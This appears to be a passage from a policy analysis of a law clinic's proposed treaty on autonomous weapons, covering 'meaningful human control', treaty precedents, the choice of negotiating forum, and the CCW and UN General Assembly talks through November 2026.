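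The legal comparison is fair, but it also shows that a vague standard can remain unclear for decades, which is a long time to wait for a rule about weapons. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for the Nicaraguan contras' violations because it lacked "effective control" of their operations. According to the clinic's 2016 paper, the court did not elaborate then on what would have sufficed, and explained 21 years later, in a 2007 judgment, that the control must extend to the specific operation.

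Interpretations of "meaningful human control" also differ on what people are supposed to control. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that the phrase was spreading without "over individual attacks", so some readers took it to mean control over weapons systems and others control over their critical functions. The 2019 proposal refers instead to control over "the use of force", which covers policing but is less precise than Article 36's original wording.

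The United States and Israel preferred the phrase "appropriate human judgment". Docherty argued that judgment is only a thought process, while someone in control can also act on it, for instance by aborting an attack when civilians arrive. She rejected "intervention" as weaker still, since it implies that people can interfere with events without directing them. But the ability to intervene is only one of the components she lists, and the proposal does not require it for every weapon. The more important disagreement is about timing. Israel held that human judgment was already present when people designed, tested and deployed a weapon. A treaty could address that by limiting the time between a person's assessment and the strike, whichever term it used.

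Moyes thought some states also feared that a treaty with such a wide scope would cover weapons they already owned. Docherty replied that the scope is broad so that no dangerous system escapes examination, while the restrictions are narrower and aimed at future systems. This is convincing for Iron Dome but less so for landmines. Moyes named landmines among the weapons that use target profiles, and the proposal lists weight as an example of the data a banned system might use to represent people. A state that never joined the Mine Ban Treaty could reasonably conclude that the proposal would outlaw its anti-personnel mines.

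### From a ban to prohibitions plus regulation

In 2018 the United Nations Association of the UK, a member of the coalition, still described the coalition's aim as a pre-emptive ban (UNA-UK, 2018). The 2019 proposal keeps the language of a ban. Its combination of rules is meant "effectively to ban" fully autonomous weapons and other systems that soldiers use as such.

The reason for the change is in those last words. When the test is human control, the same drone can pass on one mission and fail on another, as in the illustration above, and a ban on types of weapon cannot account for that difference. Docherty presented the positive obligations as filling this gap and denied that they created exceptions to the prohibitions.

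The positive obligations, however, lack the ease of enforcement that the clinic had claimed for a ban in 2014, because somebody would have to examine individual attacks with every weapon that the treaty did not prohibit outright. The proposal is better law than the earlier demand, since it fits weapons that militaries already use and few people want to abolish, but compliance with it is harder to verify.

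The coalition also changed how it used the term "killer robots". *Stopping Killer Robots*, a later Stop Killer Robots guide for policy makers, defines them as all systems that apply force to a target based on sensor data. This definition includes Phalanx, though the coalition does not want to ban it. The guide keeps the three obligations and puts weapons that target people first among the prohibitions.

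To show that the structure was not a novelty, the clinic looked for precedents in existing treaties. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), with Docherty as lead writer and four of the same students contributing, finds one for each part:

| Part of the proposal | Main precedents |
|---|---|
| General obligation | The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which states the principle of distinction and then gives detailed rules for applying it |
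| Ban on uncontrolled systems | Treaties against anti-personnel mines, biological weapons and chemical weapons |
| Ban on targeting people | Human rights treaties on dignity and discrimination |
| Positive obligations | The same protocol's duty to take precautions in attack; the Arms Trade Treaty's duty to assess risks before exporting |

A general duty with specific rules beneath it has strong precedents. The Mine Ban Treaty is also a good model for the control-based prohibition, since it bans mines set off by the victim but permits those a soldier detonates by remote control. The report addresses worries that a ban would hinder civilian technology by citing the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which did not stop surgeons from using lasers on eyes.

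The ban on targeting people has much less precedent. Human rights treaties protect dignity in general, and the cluster munitions convention mentions it in connection with helping victims, but neither prohibits a weapon because of how it represents the person it strikes. The report also draws on a survey of 36 sets of AI principles, 64 percent of which included human control of technology, but those principles are not binding. States could still adopt this ban, but it would be a new kind of rule.

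The report's general obligation is broader than the proposal's stated scope. According to the report, a duty about the use of force would cover algorithms throughout the targeting process. That could include software that recommends targets to a human officer, although the treaty is supposed to apply to weapons that select and engage targets themselves. Negotiators would have to choose between the broader and narrower scope.

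### The proposal and the 2026 draft

The CCW's expert group has been working on its own draft, which Le Poidevin (2026), reporting for Reuters in March, described as a non-binding text that could lead to negotiations on prohibitions and regulations. States ended their November conference without a mandate to negotiate, as Stanciuc reported in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026), so the text remains a draft.

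The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Like the clinic's scope, this characterisation is based on what the system does, not how advanced it is. It is narrower because it covers only lethal systems and only armed conflict, the CCW's field, which excludes police use.

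The coalition's requests to the expert group follow the 2019 structure closely. Stop Killer Robots (2025) asked for a broad characterisation with prohibitions and positive obligations within it. In *Box IV* (2026), its statement on the draft's preventive measures, the coalition welcomed a paragraph on understanding a system's effects in its context of use, which corresponds to the clinic's decision-making component. It also wanted states to restore wording on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, the first two of which are among the clinic's technological components.

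In the same statement, the coalition differed from the draft on two larger points. The draft described its measures as "in addition to" states' legal obligations, and the coalition wanted those words deleted so that the measures could become law. It also still pressed for a specific prohibition on anti-personnel systems, partly because developers can reduce but not eliminate bias in them.

The group's chair tried to accommodate both sides' choice of noun. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a background paper of his on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the clinic's "control" with the Americans' "judgment", but replaces "meaningful" with the kind of context-specific adjective that Docherty and Article 36 had argued against.

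The clinic's influence on the coalition is easy to document. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020) expressly draws on both clinic papers and repeats long passages almost word for word, including the word "could" in the passage about weapons that target people. The commentary brought the clinic's drafting to the expert group in May 2020. The resemblance between the proposal and the later draft is much weaker evidence of influence on governments, because the Non-Aligned Movement and the Red Cross had also called for combining prohibitions with regulations.

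## Where to negotiate, and what states have agreed

States could turn a proposal like the clinic's into law by adding a protocol to the CCW, where any one member can block it, or by writing a separate treaty, either among willing governments or through the UN General Assembly. The United States, Russia and China would at least have accepted the text of a protocol. A separate treaty could be much stricter, but those countries would probably not join it.

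In December 2021, the clinic and Human Rights Watch raised the alternatives to the CCW in *Crunch Time*. Campaigners had hoped the CCW's review conference that month would open negotiations. It produced ten days of further meetings instead, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*.

### The case for leaving the CCW

In November 2022 the two organisations published *An Agenda for Action*, a 40-page report urging governments to move the talks elsewhere. Docherty was the lead author, and seven students helped research and write it, according to the clinic. *An Agenda for Action* attributed the lack of progress to the consensus rule. Over the previous year, India and Russia had repeatedly blocked proposals to negotiate, and they had also tried to keep NGOs out of the discussions.

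The report's models were the treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Docherty and her co-authors thought such negotiations worked because the participants shared a purpose, made decisions by vote, set ambitious deadlines and let in everyone who wanted to take part.

The landmine treaty shows how much voting matters. In 1996 CCW members tightened their rules on mines but would not ban them. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited governments to Ottawa at the end of 1997 to sign a ban that had not yet been written. They negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States made several demands, including an exception for Korea, and withdrew when the other delegations refused. The same disagreement would have blocked a ban in the CCW, which decides by consensus.

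Norway repeated the method after CCW states failed to agree in 2006 to negotiate on cluster munitions, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. The General Assembly voted in December 2016 to convene a conference on banning nuclear weapons, and 122 states adopted the ban in July 2017.

Docherty had worked on both of these later treaties. She had investigated cluster munition strikes in Afghanistan, Iraq and Lebanon for Human Rights Watch, giving campaigners evidence of what the weapons did to civilians. She and the clinic pressed for the nuclear treaty to include duties to help victims and clean up contaminated land, and states included both. She therefore had good reason to believe a small legal team could influence a treaty once negotiations were open.

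But the "common purpose" of these processes depends partly on which states attend. Delegations agreed on a strong text in Dublin because most of the states that relied on cluster munitions had stayed away.

### Would it matter without the military powers?

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the coalition's campaign with those against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, and concluded that the coalition had modelled its strategy on earlier successes rather than on the problem it faced. Autonomy is a function that software can add to many kinds of weapon, whereas a landmine is a physical object, and by the 1990s surgeons had treated thousands of people who had stepped on one. Autonomy also shares much of its technology with civilian products, and militaries expect far more from it than they did from landmines.

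The lack of victims is a weaker point now than it was in 2021. Activists say armed drones have independently struck targets in a few conflict zones, though not yet on a large scale, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). But wreckage rarely shows whether a pilot or a program chose the target, so investigators have no equivalent of the unexploded bomblets they could count in a Lebanese field. Enforcing a treaty would raise the same problem. An inspector can find a stockpile of mines, but only an army's own logs would show whether an operator had limited a drone's search to 20 minutes.

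Supporters of a separate treaty reply that it would also affect states that never joined, by making the weapons disreputable. Docherty said in 2022 that a treaty would help prevent arms races by stigmatising the removal of human control.

Some evidence supports this. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, yet in 2014 the Obama administration limited American use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped producing them in 2016, citing a political climate that made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. Its product was a heat-seeking cluster bomb, which the clinic's proposed treaty would also cover. Stigma thus helped end production of one kind of autonomous weapon in a country that had not signed the ban on cluster munitions.

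The evidence since then is much less encouraging. The Trump administration lifted the landmine limit in 2020. The Biden administration restored it in 2022, but sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and agreed to supply anti-personnel mines in 2024. Russia has used both weapons widely in Ukraine. Le Poidevin mentioned that some European states had recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty over Russian threats. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the nuclear ban.

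Stigma seems to work when a country has little use for a weapon, and to fail when the country fears invasion. American forces had hardly used landmines since 1991, so the 2014 policy required little change. Autonomous weapons are much harder to stigmatize because armies want them for the wars they are fighting or expect to fight. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, as Stanciuc noted. A separate treaty would probably affect exporters, investors and middle-sized armies more than the United States or Russia. That benefit is modest, but the alternative, the CCW, has not been offering a strong treaty that includes Russia.

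### Votes in New York

The General Assembly includes every UN member and decides by vote. Human Rights Watch also favoured it because delegates there could discuss ethics, human rights law and proliferation, issues overlooked in earlier talks. This suited the clinic, whose arguments about police use of autonomous weapons fall largely outside the scope of a convention on the laws of war.

In late 2023, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons and asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments and other organisations. In its submission, Human Rights Watch (2024) repeated concerns that it and the clinic had raised together, including the risk of an arms race. In December 2024, the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a second resolution, which created a new forum for discussion (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

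Officials from 96 countries attended the forum in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). On the first day, Docherty gave a statement on legal considerations, which Human Rights Watch lists as its own. She had just published the clinic's joint report on human rights law, so she could cover both war and policing. Afterwards, Stop Killer Robots urged states to meet again in New York and aim for treaty negotiations in 2026.

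States kept referring the question back to the CCW in Geneva. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in the Assembly's disarmament committee to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", with nine abstaining. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States had supported the first resolution in 2023. No more countries voted in favour than in 2024, but the request was more demanding. The Assembly could have opened its own negotiations, as it had on nuclear weapons, but it chose to ask a forum in which Russia had a veto.

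### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's expert group had finished its work in September. Since 2023 its task had been to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that this did not require anyone to negotiate a protocol.

Docherty addressed the group's last session on 1 September and urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or make it stronger (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). To get a process started, she was willing to postpone two of the clinic's demands, a ban on systems that target people and references to human rights law, which she said "can wait for negotiations".

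States weakened the draft anyway. Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The final text does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Four days earlier, Docherty had asked states to keep the references to those last four qualities. Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

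In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations. Under their plan, an expert group would meet for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft protocol that year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador preparing that part of the conference, then proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. The coalition wanted a one-year deadline (Løvold 2026). It urged states to reject any mandate that did not commit them to producing a protocol, and called such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources".

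The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen in an interview for *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) that the dispute was about the European Union's speaking rights. Delegates worked informally all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

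At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, negotiators announced a deal. States would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, and an expert group would report in 2028. Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Rauf said Russia had also insisted on removing "prohibitions and restrictions". The decision does not specify whether the instrument will be legally binding.

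Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the deal a "significant achievement", while conceding that it could also be viewed less favorably. She has a point, because states are now supposed to produce an instrument and not just elements of one. But the instrument could turn out to be voluntary guidelines, and a single state can still block it. By the coalition's own test, states should have rejected the deal. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the governments that wanted a treaty softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

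Article 8 of the CCW gave them another option. Any member can propose a new protocol, and the UN must convene a negotiating conference if a majority of members agree. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a Stop Killer Robots briefing from August, put that majority at 65 and recommended the procedure if consensus failed. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 70 members in favour of negotiations, apparently enough to convene a conference. But Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same way as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus. So although Russia could not have stopped a majority from starting negotiations, it might well have blocked the resulting protocol.

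### How many states want a treaty?

Campaigners and journalists have published several totals of supportive states, and they measure different things. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the coalition's monitoring project, Automated Decision Research, counts more than 70 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, announced midway through the November conference, counts 98 that support a binding instrument. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) rounds support to about 100.

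| States | What they supported | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | Negotiations in the CCW on the basis of the draft text | September 2025 | Automated Decision Research |
| 76, including 70 CCW members | Moving to negotiations on binding rules | September 2026 | Human Rights Watch |
| 98 | A legally binding instrument | Midway through the November 2026 conference | Stop Killer Robots |
| 130 | A legally binding instrument | Cumulative total to August 2026 | Stop Killer Robots |
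| 163 | A resolution calling for CCW negotiations on "an instrument" | 29 October 2026 | Løvold |

The figures 98 and 130 differ mostly because they count support in different settings. The 130 are all the countries that have ever expressed support for a binding instrument, including some outside the CCW, which has only 128 members. The 98 appear to be the countries that expressed support at the conference itself, where some of the 130 had no vote and others may not have spoken.

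The 163 votes are the least useful guide to support for a treaty, because the resolution left open whether the instrument would be binding. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey did not vote against it, yet three weeks later diplomats named all four among the states resisting binding rules. The figure of 98 states is a better measure of who might join negotiations soon. It is close to the 107 states that adopted the cluster munitions treaty, so a separate process would have enough participants, though not the most important ones.

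### Who might start a separate process

After the conference, the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with the risks of AI, drew the same conclusion the clinic had reached in 2022. The full title of its *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) includes the words "We must take the issue elsewhere." The coalition's executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that delay put civilians at risk, but she did not name a new forum in the remarks reporters quoted. In August the coalition had told states that starting negotiations mattered more than the choice of forum, and that more discussion in the CCW would not be enough.

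The clinic seems to have played a small part under its own name in the events of 2026. Docherty gave her September speech for Human Rights Watch. In October, Sofia Fruet of the clinic's Armed Conflict and Civilian Protection Initiative published *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026), a news round-up covering autonomous weapons in Geneva, cluster munitions in Laos and other arms issues in New York. The round-up was useful for keeping campaigners informed, but this is a much smaller role than drafting a treaty.

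The clinic has already made the legal and historical case for a separate process, and another report would probably add little. The process still needs a government willing to host it. Rauf thinks that depends on what the CCW talks produce by 2028 and on whether the treaty's supporters have the political will to leave them. Norway acted faster on cluster munitions, announcing its own conference on the day the CCW talks on those weapons failed.
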